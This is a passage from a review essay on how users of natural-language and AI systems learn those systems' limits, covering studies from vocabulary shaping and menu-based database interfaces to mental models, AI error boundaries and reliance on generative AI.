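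The obvious remedy is to accept more words. In the example, a program that recognised "delete", "remove" and "erase" would accept 60 per cent of first guesses. Furnas and colleagues report that long lists of alternative names, weighted by what people are likely to mean by each one, can multiply success rates by three to five, and that designers had almost always provided far too few names.

The trained students in the USL experiment, by contrast, shared much of their vocabulary. Vassiliou and colleagues listed the 25 nouns, verbs and adjectives that each of 17 students used most often, and a word on one student's list also appeared on about nine others. Words that occurred only once or twice in the whole set of answers made up just 6 per cent of use, and most were synonyms of more common words. The team concluded that a system could get by with a fairly small vocabulary. But these students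 had heard the same names for the same data throughout their training, whereas Furnas and colleagues were measuring what people say spontaneously. The difference suggests that people will converge on a vocabulary if they are given one.

### Imitation and error messages

A program can supply that vocabulary by using the same words over and over. Users seemed likely to pick up these words, because people tend to match the length and style of what they hear in conversation. In an analysis of 61 of President Kennedy's news conferences, for example, longer questions received longer answers. Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, tested whether imitation would be enough, or whether the program would also have to shape its users' language by rejecting any other wording.

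The participants were 48 adults from the Baltimore business community, among them schoolteachers, geologists, secretaries and professional musicians. None considered themselves experienced with computers. They played employees in an inventory department and worked through 30 memos from colleagues. In one memo, a colleague reported that a shelf had collapsed in the warehouse and only one rust-coloured ashtray had survived, so the participant had to correct the stock record. For other memos, they had to add a new product or look something up.

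This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which the experimenter read or heard each request and entered it into an ordinary command-driven program. Participants who spoke their requests used a microphone connected to a box labelled COMPUVOICE III, which contained coloured lights and lead weights.

Zoltan-Ford varied four things, each with two settings, which made 16 combinations with three people in each:

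- Participants either typed or spoke.
- The program used either familiar words ("enter", "change", "display", "product") or less familiar ones ("input", "alter", "retrieve", "item").
- Its messages were either conversational ("What do you need to do next?") or terse ("What next?").
- It either accepted any wording or accepted only requests that followed its own vocabulary and phrasing.

All participants first read several screens in which the program described what it could do, using the same terms throughout. An introductory letter told them that the program might sometimes fail to understand a message and that they should then reword it. The letter did not mention that half of them would have to use the program's own phrases.

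Participants in the restricted condition soon found that the program accepted only certain wordings. One asked for the price of small waste baskets in an ordinary sentence, and the program replied, "I don't understand. Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" The participant then typed "I need to retrieve an item", which worked. Later, the program rejected the same person's "I wish to input a new item" but accepted "I need to input an item". In the terse version, the program rejected "Display" but accepted "Display product".

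The main measure was how often people's first attempt at a memo matched the program's language exactly. Zoltan-Ford divided the 30 memos into three blocks of ten to see whether this changed with practice.

| Condition | Memos 1–10 | Memos 11–20 | Memos 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, terse | 8.17 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| Restricted, conversational | 6.50 | 9.00 | 9.50 |
| Unrestricted, terse | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
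| Unrestricted, conversational | 2.17 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Shaping worked much better than imitation. Across the session, nearly 90 per cent of first attempts in the restricted condition matched the program's language, compared with 35 per cent in the unrestricted condition. All participants had read the same kind of introduction, so the difference came from the rejections and the messages that came with them.

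Users did imitate the program to some extent. Those who saw conversational messages averaged 4.9 words per request and those who saw terse ones averaged 3.1, close to the program's own averages of 5.1 and 2.9. About 78 per cent of unrestricted requests contained the program's verb. They usually failed the exact test because of small differences, such as an added "please" or a missing "product". Several users of the conversational version said they normally used "would like" rather than "want" or "need". A parser that looked for the verb and ignored the rest would have understood most of these requests, though it would still have missed requests that used "add" for "enter".

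Terse wording was easier to learn, probably because a two-word command leaves less room for variation. In the restricted condition, users of the conversational version made 2.8 times as many false starts as users of the terse version, most of them early on. Whether people spoke or typed made no detectable difference, nor did the familiarity of the program's vocabulary. With so few people in each combination, these null results are weak evidence, but they suggest that people can adopt a computer's words even when they would not have chosen them.

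The restriction had modest drawbacks. The program rejected an average of 10.5 messages per restricted user, about one for every three memos. These users said afterwards that they had not felt hampered, and some remarked that a computer was bound to require consistency. However, their satisfaction with computers did not rise over the session, while that of unrestricted users did.

### Spoken systems and weaker forms of shaping

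Later work on speech partly confirmed these results. In a Wizard-of-Oz study reported in *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004) told people only to "speak simply" to an information service. The service accepted plain requests and rejected conversational or complex ones. All the participants adapted well enough to complete their tasks, and their comments afterwards showed they had kept the acceptable form in mind throughout.

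The same researchers had less success when they tried to shape people's language without rejecting anything. They had designed Speech Graffiti, a simplified spoken language for getting information from computers. To find films at a particular cinema, a caller might say "theater is Manor" and then "what is title?" In an earlier study, six of 23 users never learned to use it proficiently. Some went through the tutorial, said they understood, and forgot what to say as soon as they started.

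Tomko and Rosenfeld (2006), in *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti*, therefore tried a gentler method. A new version of the system also understood many ordinary requests, such as "Could you tell me what movies are showing at the Manor?", and confirmed each one by repeating it in the standard form, which they hoped callers would gradually adopt. Twenty-nine people without significant programming experience used either the new version or the original, which answered requests outside its grammar with only an error beep. Callers kept to the standard language in 63.8 per cent of utterances with the new version and 64.6 per cent with the original.

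Tomko and Rosenfeld concluded that correct answers to ordinary questions had encouraged people to keep asking them, and that this outweighed any example set by the confirmations. The comparison is imperfect because everyone who used the original version had a tutorial, while some users of the new version did not. Still, the result agrees with Zoltan-Ford's finding that people imitate a computer only loosely if it understands them anyway.

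The figure for the original system is harder to explain by rejection alone. The system rejected its users' mistakes, yet about a third of what they said was still outside the language. One likely reason is that a beep doesn't show what would have worked, whereas Zoltan-Ford's error messages repeated the accepted words every time. Speech recognition may also have made the rejections less consistent than those of a hidden experimenter applying a fixed rule. A recogniser can mishear a correctly worded request, and a caller who hears a beep may then abandon wording that was correct.

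People also had more to learn with Speech Graffiti. Participants coped quite well with statements such as "theater is Manor", but they had trouble with "what is" followed by a category name. They seem to have taken this as a general invitation to ask about the category, so they made up their own questions. Tomko and Rosenfeld proposed replacing "what is" with "list", which sounds less like ordinary English and might lead people to improvise less. They also planned to replace the silent example with an explicit correction beginning "I think you meant".

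### Learning the wording without learning the coverage

People can evidently learn a form of words quickly if the system immediately rejects every departure from it, always applies the same rule and shows them a wording that works. This does not show that they can learn a system's conceptual coverage in the same way. In Zoltan-Ford's experiment, every memo asked for something the program could do, and the error message named all three kinds of operation. A user of the terse version could begin every task with "enter product", "change product" or "display product" and let the program ask for the details. The participants learned to use three short sentences reliably, which is useful, but they had little to discover about the program's limits.

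If one memo had asked which supplier was most often late, and the program had held no such records, the participant would probably have kept rephrasing, like someone asking the company database about salaries. No wording would have worked, so the participant would have had no successful attempt to show what to change. To test whether people learn this kind of limit, an experimenter would have to include impossible tasks, record how long people persisted with them, and then see whether they recognised other tasks as impossible without trying them.

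Users can also follow a system's rules without an accurate idea of its abilities. Some of Zoltan-Ford's participants, including people whose version accepted anything, kept to the program's words because they were "afraid that it wouldn't work otherwise". Others in the unrestricted condition tried different words and were pleasantly surprised. Restricted users tended to announce a change to a stock record and then wait for a prompt, although the program let them put everything in one message. They worked smoothly, but probably underestimated what the program could do, much as the users of PLANES had when they retyped whole questions.

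Shaping also needs a system that can detect when a request is outside its limits. A hand-written grammar automatically rejects wording it doesn't cover. Detecting requests for content the system lacks is much harder, and harder still for an LLM, so people who try to teach users an LLM's failure patterns have to supply the examples of failure themselves. Of these early experiments, only Shneiderman's showed people asking fewer questions that went beyond a system's content. Its participants had spent 25 minutes with a booklet and a small table of employees, and no computer ever answered them, so they had not learned this from rejections.

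## Systems built to reveal their own limits

Shaping leaves users to adjust to the system. Designers can spare them this work by making the system accept almost anything they are likely to type, display everything it can process, or explain each failure well enough for them to recover. Designers tried all three from the 1970s onwards, but few tested whether users came to understand the system's limits any better.

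### Widening coverage

Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, built an electronic mail program with no menus, help or manual, and revised it until it understood most of what beginners typed. The 67 participants had never used electronic mail. They received eight tasks, such as "get rid of any memo which is about morale", worded to avoid suggesting commands. If the program did not recognise a command, a hidden operator decided whether a parser could reasonably handle it, and if so typed an equivalent that worked. The team regularly studied the logs and extended the program to cover the kinds of command it had missed.

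The first version needed a lot of help. One person trying to delete the morale memo typed "morale", "destroy morale memo", "erase morale memo", "throw away memo" and "clear morale memo", and all five failed.

Across the study, people typed 1,070 commands, not counting repeated attempts, answers to prompts and phrases copied from the instructions. The first version could interpret 7 per cent of them and the final version 76 per cent. This comparison favours the final version, because the team had revised it to fit those same commands. A fairer comparison is the average success rate among each version's own users, which was 3 per cent for the first version and 80 per cent for the last. Midway through the study, the experimenters began the demonstration by asking each person to type "time", which was also the answer to the first task. That may have helped later users a little, but it cannot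 explain most of the rise.

A few of the team's 30 changes produced most of the improvement. The original command names came from existing mail systems, and when people used a verb, they chose one of those names only 26 per cent of the time. A third of all commands needed the program to recognise the three most common synonyms for each term, and a quarter needed it to identify messages by sender, subject or date as well as by number. Later changes helped much less, and no more than 1 per cent of commands needed any one of the last 14.

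Thompson and colleagues had objected to this method a year earlier. Designers often collected the questions their system had rejected and extended the system to accept them. The group argued that this produced "spotty coverage", in which one wording works and a similar one fails, so users find it harder to generalise about what the system accepts. The designer also has no clear way to tell when the job is finished.

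The mail program shows what they meant. Its final version would have accepted "destroy morale memo" and "erase morale memo", but apparently not "throw away memo" or "clear morale memo". Someone who had seen the first two work would have good reason to expect the others to work too. The American archaeologist in Watt's story went wrong by reasoning from successes in the same way. Wider coverage gives users more successes to reason from.

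Good and colleagues tried to avoid patchy coverage. When people typed "#3" or "memo 3" instead of "3", the team wrote a rule that combined any of five nouns with an optional number sign, so that "letter #3" also worked. This is close to Watt's advice to build users' likely guesses into the grammar. Neither team tested whether wide but uneven coverage led users to form worse expectations than narrow coverage did, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

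Another drawback was that the final version misread many of the commands that still failed, instead of rejecting them. Some people typed "To Dennis Wixon" to begin a message, and the program treated this as a request to list the messages already sent to Wixon. Others typed "print" to see a message on the screen, and the program treated this as a request for a paper copy. These users could probably see that something had gone wrong, but people may not notice when a program misreads a database question.

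All this concerned the range of wording the system could understand. People already knew from paper mail what a mail system should do, and Good and colleagues doubted that the method would suit a task with no familiar counterpart, such as finding errors in a computer program. They also left open whether the method would work for a larger system. Even with mail, a few people tried to take back a message they had sent, or expected the program to keep a log of outgoing mail as a secretary would. The program could do neither, and recognizing more synonyms would not have added these functions.

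### Showing only what is possible

Thompson and colleagues at Texas Instruments took the opposite approach with NLMENU. The user built a question by choosing words and phrases from menus instead of typing it. The menus filled the upper half of the screen, and the growing sentence appeared below. At each point NLMENU highlighted only the items that could come next.

Tennant, Ross and colleagues explain in *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* how NLMENU chose which menu items to highlight. Its parser took in one item at a time and tracked every grammatical analysis that was still possible. Each unfinished analysis needed a particular piece next, such as a phrase describing "parts", and a table derived from the grammar listed the categories of word that could begin that piece. NLMENU combined the lists for all the unfinished analyses and highlighted the matching items. After the user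 chose one, it discarded the analyses that no longer fitted and repeated the process.

One of the databases they used had three tables, for suppliers, parts and shipments. A user who wanted the red parts sold by suppliers with a status above 10 could build the query like this.

| The user chooses | The menus then offer, among other things |
|---|---|
| Find | parts, suppliers, shipments |
| parts | whose part color is, whose part city is, which are supplied by |
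| whose part color is | a list of colours |
| red | and, or, the command to run the query |
| and | more phrases describing parts |
| which are supplied by | suppliers |
| suppliers | whose supplier city is, whose supplier status is |
| whose supplier status is | greater than, less than, between |
| greater than | a way to enter or choose a number |
| 10 | the command to run the query |

The finished sentence reads "Find parts whose part color is red and which are supplied by suppliers whose supplier status is greater than 10". The menus offer only words that lead to a sentence the program can process, so the user cannot enter any other kind. The menus also show the program's conceptual coverage. After "parts", the user sees phrases for a part's number, name, city, colour and weight, but none for its price. The students who used PLANES could have discovered such a gap only by asking about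 it.

NLMENU's users also did not have to know the limits of its English, because they only had to read it. People can easily understand a restricted form of English that they would find hard to write.

Users could still build an ambiguous sentence from the menus. In "courses which are prerequisites of courses whose course department is Computer Science and whose course credits is 3", the three-credit condition could apply to either set of courses. NLMENU then displayed both readings, using numbers and indentation to show which phrase went with which noun, and the user picked one.

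In return, users could no longer phrase questions in their own way. NLMENU usually offered one wording for each query, often a stilted one. Database size was a more serious limit. Thompson and colleagues found that people began to have trouble finding the right item when a database had more than about ten tables, or tables with more than about 20 columns. Scrolling and similar techniques could delay the problem, but they accepted that menus would eventually become too large for the approach to work.

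The evidence that NLMENU helped people is thin. The papers mostly describe and demonstrate the system, though both mention pilot studies, modelled on Tennant's test of PLANES, in which beginners and experienced computer users solved every problem. Participants said that the odd phrasing did not bother them. When they were unsure which item to choose, they looked at the inactive menus for hints about what might come later, and they could freely erase a choice and try another.

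Neither paper reports how many people took part or what problems they solved. The pilot studies used the small database of suppliers and parts, not the naval records that PLANES covered. The team had built an NLMENU version of the PLANES interface, but they lacked the original data, so nobody compared the two systems on the same problems. Tennant and colleagues also advertise a "0% failure rate", but this follows from the system's design rather than from an experiment. The program can process every sentence users can build with it, but some users may not find one that expresses their question.

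### Kaleidoscope

Cha (1991), in *Kaleidoscope*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, points out that NLMENU and similar systems could not express "Which students earn more salary than their advisors?", because they had no pronouns or other means of referring back to someone already mentioned. These systems could also guide users into questions that made little sense. For example, a grammar that lets one time phrase follow another will let a user ask who wrote books "in 1983 in 1985".

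Cha's system, Kaleidoscope, used the same kind of menu but took more account of meaning. Every query began with a question word such as "who" or "which", which kept the first menu short. In Cha's main example, ten steps produce the query "Who wrote which 'DATABASE' books published by 'McGraw-Hill' since 1982". After "published by", the system ran the unfinished query and listed only the two publishers that had a matching book. After "since", it listed five years. This greatly reduced the chance that a completed query would return an empty result.

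The system could also warn users about a contradiction before they finished the query. Suppose a university's database includes a rule that students never teach courses numbered 400 or above. A user who began to ask which instructors of course 445 were students would see a warning as soon as they chose "students".

Cha calculated when longer menus save time. After "books", a system can offer the single word "whose" and then a second menu of eight properties, or it can list all eight phrases, such as "whose title is" and "whose length is", at once. The longer menu saves a step for people who want one of those phrases, but it gives everyone else more to read. If people read the whole menu and the computer responds instantly, Cha estimates the longer version saves time overall only if at least 66 per cent of users want one of the eight phrases at that point. On Cha's own machine, which took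 about seven seconds to update the menus, 27 per cent would have been enough. As computers became faster, the best design therefore shifted towards shorter menus and more steps, which hide more of what the system can do.

Cha suggested other ways to manage large menus, such as grouping related terms under a heading or giving users only part of the vocabulary. With these methods, too, the screen shows less of what the system can do. The thesis contains no user test, and Cha left a comparison of menus with typed queries to future research.

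### Explaining the failure

When users can type anything, some requests will fail, but the system can at least explain why. RENDEZVOUS, which Edgar Codd and colleagues built at IBM in the 1970s, started a clarification dialogue when a question was ambiguous, incomplete or outside its coverage. It then restated the query in its own English for the user to approve. Users did not have to guess what to change, but they had to check the restatement, which was not always easy.

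RENDEZVOUS also used keywords to mark out-of-scope requests. If a designer has listed "salary" as a topic the company database lacks, the program can tell the user to stop rephrasing, which it could not do from an ordinary dictionary. But the designer has to anticipate each topic and cannot list everything the database lacks.

A message that identifies where the analysis failed is easier to produce and less useful. When a user typed "destroy morale memo" in the first version of the Digital mail program, it replied that it had stopped understanding at "destroy". This was accurate, and the user sensibly tried another verb, but the message did not indicate which verb would work or whether the program could delete memos at all.

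Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP, a database interface developed at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, handled questions that the system understood but that rested on a false assumption. Suppose someone asks a university database which students failed Greek in the spring, and nobody taught Greek that term. The answer "none" is true, but it suggests that everyone passed. When a query returned nothing, CO-OP checked the parts of the question separately and reported the smallest part that matched nothing. In this case, it would report that there was no Greek course in the spring. This corrected the user's assumption before they asked further questions based on it, such as what the pass rate was.

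CO-OP could correct users' false beliefs about the data without special knowledge of universities, because it needed only the structure of the question and the contents of the database. According to Thompson and colleagues, an expert could adapt it to a new subject within hours. Its method works only for concepts the system covers. It cannot help with a question about salaries if the database has nowhere to record them, because the program then has no query to break into parts. Cha complained that systems of this kind gave users relevant information only after they had finished a query that was bound to fail. Kaleidoscope's early warnings were meant to prevent that wasted effort.

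### Errors with the permitted words on display

Hone and Baber tested whether people stay within a system's limits when those limits are visible. Their first experiment used a mock-up of a voice-operated cash machine. Its screens listed the available commands, much as ordinary cash machines did, and users had to read one aloud. All 22 participants had used ordinary cash machines. They watched a demonstration, then spoke each of the 14 permitted words and phrases at least three times to train the speech recogniser. Hone and Baber expected them to keep to the commands easily.

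Even so, 15 of the 22 made a total of 20 errors by saying something the machine could not accept. Five people used a valid command at the wrong time. Four of them asked for cash on a screen, such as the balance display, where the only options were "service", which led back to the main menu, and "quit". The fifth said "order statement" on the opening screen. In five other cases, people changed the wording of an available option, adding "pounds" after an amount of money or leaving "order" out of "order statement". People also often paused mid-phrase, which the recogniser could not handle, but Hone and Baber did not count these pauses.

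The people who asked for cash too early knew that the machine dispensed cash and what to call it. They wanted to reach their next goal, and "service" matched nothing they wanted. Those who added "pounds" seem to have read the menu as a list of things they could ask for rather than as a script. A display can therefore show a system's conceptual coverage without showing how strictly the system limits wording. Hone and Baber suggested offering the next likely goal on each screen and tolerating small variations in wording.

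Their second experiment compared two versions of a telephone banking service, with 15 people using each. One read out the options and told callers to repeat one of them. The other asked open questions such as "which service do you require?" and accepted a wider range of phrases, but did not list them. Callers who heard the options completed an average of 2.6 of their four tasks, compared with 1.1 for those asked open questions. The callers who heard the options departed from the permitted words only twice, both times by saying "other" instead of "others", and agreed much more strongly that they always knew what to say.

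These callers kept to the options much better than the cash machine users had. Hone and Baber suggest that spoken options are a stronger cue than written ones, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and equipment. The wording of a prompt does matter. They cite a telephone study by Candace Kamm in which 54.5 per cent of people answered "will you accept this call?" with a plain yes or no. When the prompt told them to say one or the other, 80.5 per cent did.

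Callers who heard open questions often misjudged failures that the system didn't explain. The system rejected 78 of their inputs. In 40 cases the wording was acceptable and the recogniser had failed, so the right response was to repeat the same words. Callers had a chance to try again after 35 of these failures, and they repeated themselves 17 times and rephrased 18 times. In 12 other cases, callers answered a question about services by naming a type of account, such as savings, after the system had rejected an answer that named a valid service. They had apparently concluded from the recognition error that they were giving the wrong kind of answer.

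Callers handled recognition failures better when fewer answers were possible. After a failure on a yes-or-no question, they repeated themselves in all six cases, but they did so in only six of 21 cases when the question was which service they wanted. A caller who knows that "yes" must be an acceptable answer can infer that the system misrecognized it, but without knowing the permitted answers, a caller cannot tell whether the system misrecognized the words or does not accept them.

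Hone and Baber describe a spoken system whose developers, Ronnie Smith and Richard Hipp, found that an experimenter had to stay in the room and tell users when the machine had misheard them or when a word was not in its vocabulary. The comments helped, but they came from a person who could see what had gone wrong. This is good evidence that users need explanations, though not that any particular explanation works.

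### Why graphical interfaces largely avoided the problem

An ordinary cash machine would have prevented most of these errors. A person looking at their balance may still want cash, but if the only buttons are "service" and "quit", they cannot ask for it at the wrong time. They also cannot add "pounds" to a button marked 50. Graphical interfaces work in the same way. People do not need an accurate idea of the system's language, because the interface only lets them enter what the system accepts.

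Even when a graphical interface prevents people from making requests the system cannot carry out, they can still fail to find the functions it offers. In *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces*, Whiteside, Jones and colleagues (1985) tested 76 people with varying levels of experience on seven systems that used typed commands, menus or icons. The style of interface was unrelated to how well people performed or what they preferred, but careful design did make a difference. Users of all three styles had trouble with feedback, help and finding their way around.

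Using menus to reveal a system's limits also depends on having a list of functions short enough to display. Hone and Baber cite a recommendation that spoken menus offer at most four options at a time, because callers have to remember them. NLMENU could show far more options, but it became hard to use as databases grew.

Menus can cover many more requests than they have items. If a request has five parts and each part has ten options, 50 items are enough for 10⁵ = 100,000 different requests. But the menus accurately show what the system can do only if it can handle every combination they allow. NLMENU's designers could ensure this because they had written the grammar that generated the menus.

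LLM designers have no such grammar. They could put "summarise", "translate" and "calculate" on a menu, but an LLM may do one calculation correctly and get a similar one wrong. The menu would list the kinds of task people can request without showing which requests of each kind the LLM can handle.

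## Research on users' mental models

When a menu cannot show which requests a system will get right, people have to predict this from their own idea of how the system behaves, which psychologists call a mental model. From the early 1980s, researchers in human-computer interaction studied how people form mental models and whether better models make people better users.

Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 empirical studies, calls its use "conceptually fragmented". In particular, knowing how a system works inside is different from knowing when it fails. Experiments suggest that explaining how a system works helps people infer when it will fail only if the explanation is of the right kind.

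### Norman's calculator users

The psychologist Donald Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguished the designer's conceptual model of a system from the user's mental model of it. A conceptual model should be accurate, consistent and complete, but users cannot see it. They see only what Norman called the system image (the system's displays, responses and instructions) and build their own model from that.

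Users of the early database interfaces had to build their mental models from little more than an empty input line and the system's answers and rejections. With an LLM, even the designer has an incomplete model of the system.

Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of pocket calculator while they thought aloud. They had reasonable experience with the machines, but their mental models were incomplete and full of doubts. Norman also describes such models as unstable, because people forget the details of a system they haven't used for a while and confuse it with similar ones. People also have trouble "running" a model, or working out in their heads what a series of actions would do.

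Many of the calculator users had habits that Norman called superstitious. Only one type of calculator needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all of them, often pressing the button several times. One woman wrote intermediate results on paper because she feared accidentally erasing the memory. Another person always pressed ENTER twice and admitted that this was "just a superstition".

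Norman thought these habits made some sense. An extra key press takes almost no effort, and a rule that works on every calculator saves people from remembering how each one differs. The PLANES users who retyped whole questions similarly accepted extra work in exchange for a simpler rule. But someone who never uses the calculator's memory never discovers that it is safe. Norman did not test whether a better explanation would have changed these habits.

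### Explaining a control panel

Kieras and Bovair ran such a test in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983), also published as a journal article in 1984. The device was a small panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

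Half the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and an explanation based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a starship's phasers (energy weapons). Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector chose an accumulator, and the matching button sent its energy to the phasers. This second group had to pass a quiz on the explanation before starting the same training as the rote group.

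| Measure | Rote group | Group with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures across three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

The shortcuts are the best sign that people were reasoning from the explanation. Kieras and Bovair had designed four of the procedures to include unnecessary steps. If the booster had failed, for example, its light stayed off when the user switched on the power. Someone who knew that all the power passed through the booster could stop there, without setting the selector and pressing the button as they had been trained to do.

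However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the explanation and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their total training was more than six minutes longer. The explanation was worthwhile only if they valued the better retention and the shortcuts.

The explanation also sometimes led people to conclude wrongly that the device could not work, so they never pressed the button. Such mistakes made up 28 per cent of errors in the group that studied the explanation (about 49 cases) and 5 per cent in the rote group (about 15), even though the first group made far fewer errors overall.

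Participants also missed some conclusions they could have drawn from the explanation. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. This meant that the fault was in the phasers and that switching to the other accumulator would not help, but at least 80 per cent of each group tried switching.

### Which explanations helped

Kieras and Bovair thought the explanation worked because it let people infer what to do. To test this, they asked ten other people to work out the procedures for themselves. In the first round of malfunctions, the five who knew how the device worked tried an average of 9.2 actions per malfunction, compared with 23.1 for the five who didn't. By the final round, the two groups were equally efficient. Trial and error was eventually enough, but the device had only four controls and a handful of possible faults.

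The explanation had combined a familiar story, some reasons for the design and a description of how the controls routed the power. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) separated these parts in an experiment with 30 people, who again had to work out the procedures.

| What people learned beforehand | Average actions tried |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the workings | 24.3 |
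| The story and its physics, without the controls | 17.7 |
| How the controls route power, without the story | 6.3 |
| How the controls route power, with the story | 6.3 |

The version without the controls was about as long as the others. It described the reaction of matter with antimatter and the storage of energy in "energon rings", and people had to pass a quiz on it too. The apparent improvement from 24.3 to 17.7 was not statistically reliable. Knowing how the controls routed power made a large difference, even when components had meaningless names such as "pulser".

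Telling people that an LLM predicts the next piece of text is more like explaining the device's physics than showing them its wiring diagram. The explanation is true, unlike the one about energon rings, but it doesn't let people work out which of two similar requests the LLM will get right.

Such an explanation may even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter under time pressure. The assistant suggested the next sentence, and the team had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions. Everyone saw a video on how to use the assistant, but one group's video also explained how it worked.

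The team expected the explanation to help people catch the mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, those who had seen it accepted suggestions that contained errors 11 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the others. In the main experiment, however, people who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

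Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant made people trust it too much. The choice of errors may also have mattered, because LLMs usually write grammatical English and a person who understood the technology had some reason to stop checking for grammatical mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the explanation could not have helped anyone predict them.

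### Learning when an AI adviser errs

People can also learn when a system fails by watching its results, even if they don't know how it works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with an imaginary AI adviser called Marvin. Marvin represented a classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as patients who are likely or unlikely to return to hospital. Classifiers were a common kind of AI adviser before LLMs. The team called the line between Marvin's correct and incorrect answers the error boundary.

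Participants played a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came past, and Marvin classified each one as defective or not. The participant could accept this advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its advice is worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A person who did not know when Marvin erred therefore had to be confident of its overall accuracy before accepting any advice. Someone who knew the error boundary could accept all the good advice and avoid the losses. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, because the computer had generated the rule for defects at random, so they had to learn when Marvin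 erred to score well.

On average, people got closer to the best possible score as they played. Bansal and colleagues describe how one worker learned that Marvin was wrong about small circles:

- After losing money on a small red circle, she started overriding Marvin on small red circles.
- She continued to accept advice on small blue circles and lost money on those too, until she learned to override it there as well.
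- She then slipped and accepted advice on another small red circle.
- After that loss she realised that colour was irrelevant, and from about the 45th object she made almost no mistakes.

Her first rule was too narrow, which left her with a false positive expectation about small blue circles. Another player might have made the rule too broad and distrusted Marvin on every small object. This false negative expectation would have cost the player 4 cents for each piece of good advice they rejected. In this game, people could notice such a mistake only by accepting the advice again, because pressing the button earned nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong.

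### Simple and consistent errors

The team then varied the error boundary. People scored better when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as objects gained more visible features, because people had more possible explanations to consider for each error. But scores rose when the team added a condition to a single combination, which made the description longer but the errors more specific.

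Grudin and Norman (1991), in *Language Evolution and Human-Computer Interaction*, point out that a consistent rule covers many cases, while people must learn each exception individually. English speakers remember irregular verbs mainly because they use them often, and irregular verbs that become rare tend to become regular. People may likewise remember a system's failures if they meet them every week and forget the unusual ones.

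The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered as well. In the experiments above, Marvin was always wrong about objects that fitted the description and always right about the rest. The team compared this version with three less consistent ones.

| Chance of error if the object fits the description | Chance of error otherwise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | More people made the best choice as they played |
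| 70% | 0% | People still improved, but found it harder to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | The share making the best choice stayed near half |

In the last version, a loss no longer proved that an object belonged to the group Marvin got wrong. People also had less to gain from learning which objects were in that group. Accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside it earned 1 cent on average (4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15), compared with 4 cents in the other versions. The poor results may therefore reflect weak incentives as well as confusing evidence.

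Bansal and colleagues concluded that developers should prefer AI systems whose errors are simple and consistent, sometimes even over slightly more accurate ones. The experiments support this for small puzzles with quick feedback. But they hired 25 online workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really trying. That also removed anyone who tried but could not learn the boundary, much as the LADDER testers had dropped two people who made little progress. The results therefore probably overstate how easily ordinary users would learn the boundary.

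### Updates that break what users have learned

Users may lose their knowledge of what an AI system cannot do when a developer improves it. Bansal and colleagues summarise companion work in which they found that updating an AI adviser to a more accurate version could make the person and the adviser perform worse together. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right.

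An invented example using Marvin's payments shows how this can happen. Suppose the old version is right about 80 objects in every 100, and an experienced user knows which 80. The user accepts the advice on those and earns 4 cents for each, or 320 cents in total. The new version is right about 85 objects, but only 70 of them are among the original 80, so its compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5 per cent.

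A user who doesn't know about the change still accepts advice on the same 80 objects. They now earn 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents, so their earnings fall by more than half even though Marvin has become more accurate. They gain nothing from the 15 objects that Marvin newly gets right, because they still override it on those. If the new version had been right about the same 80 objects and five more, this user would have lost nothing.

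The group addressed this by penalising new errors during training, especially on cases where users had learned to trust the system. The developer has to know which cases those are. For a classifier with one task, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same test cases and compare the results. People make so many kinds of request of an LLM that no set of test cases could cover everything they have learned to rely on.

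### From classifiers to generative AI

The Marvin experiments and the work on updates date from a period when an AI adviser typically chose between a few fixed answers. Little has been done since to extend this work. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) observed that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

The most closely related recent experiment concerns AI that generates diagrams. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) caution that it is unclear how far findings about conventional algorithms apply to generative systems. They studied how people react to jaggedness, where a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at harder ones.

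The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, it got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such errors would make the tool seem unpredictable.

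Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People lowered their general expectations of AI more after seeing errors on simple diagrams, but this barely affected what they were willing to pay.

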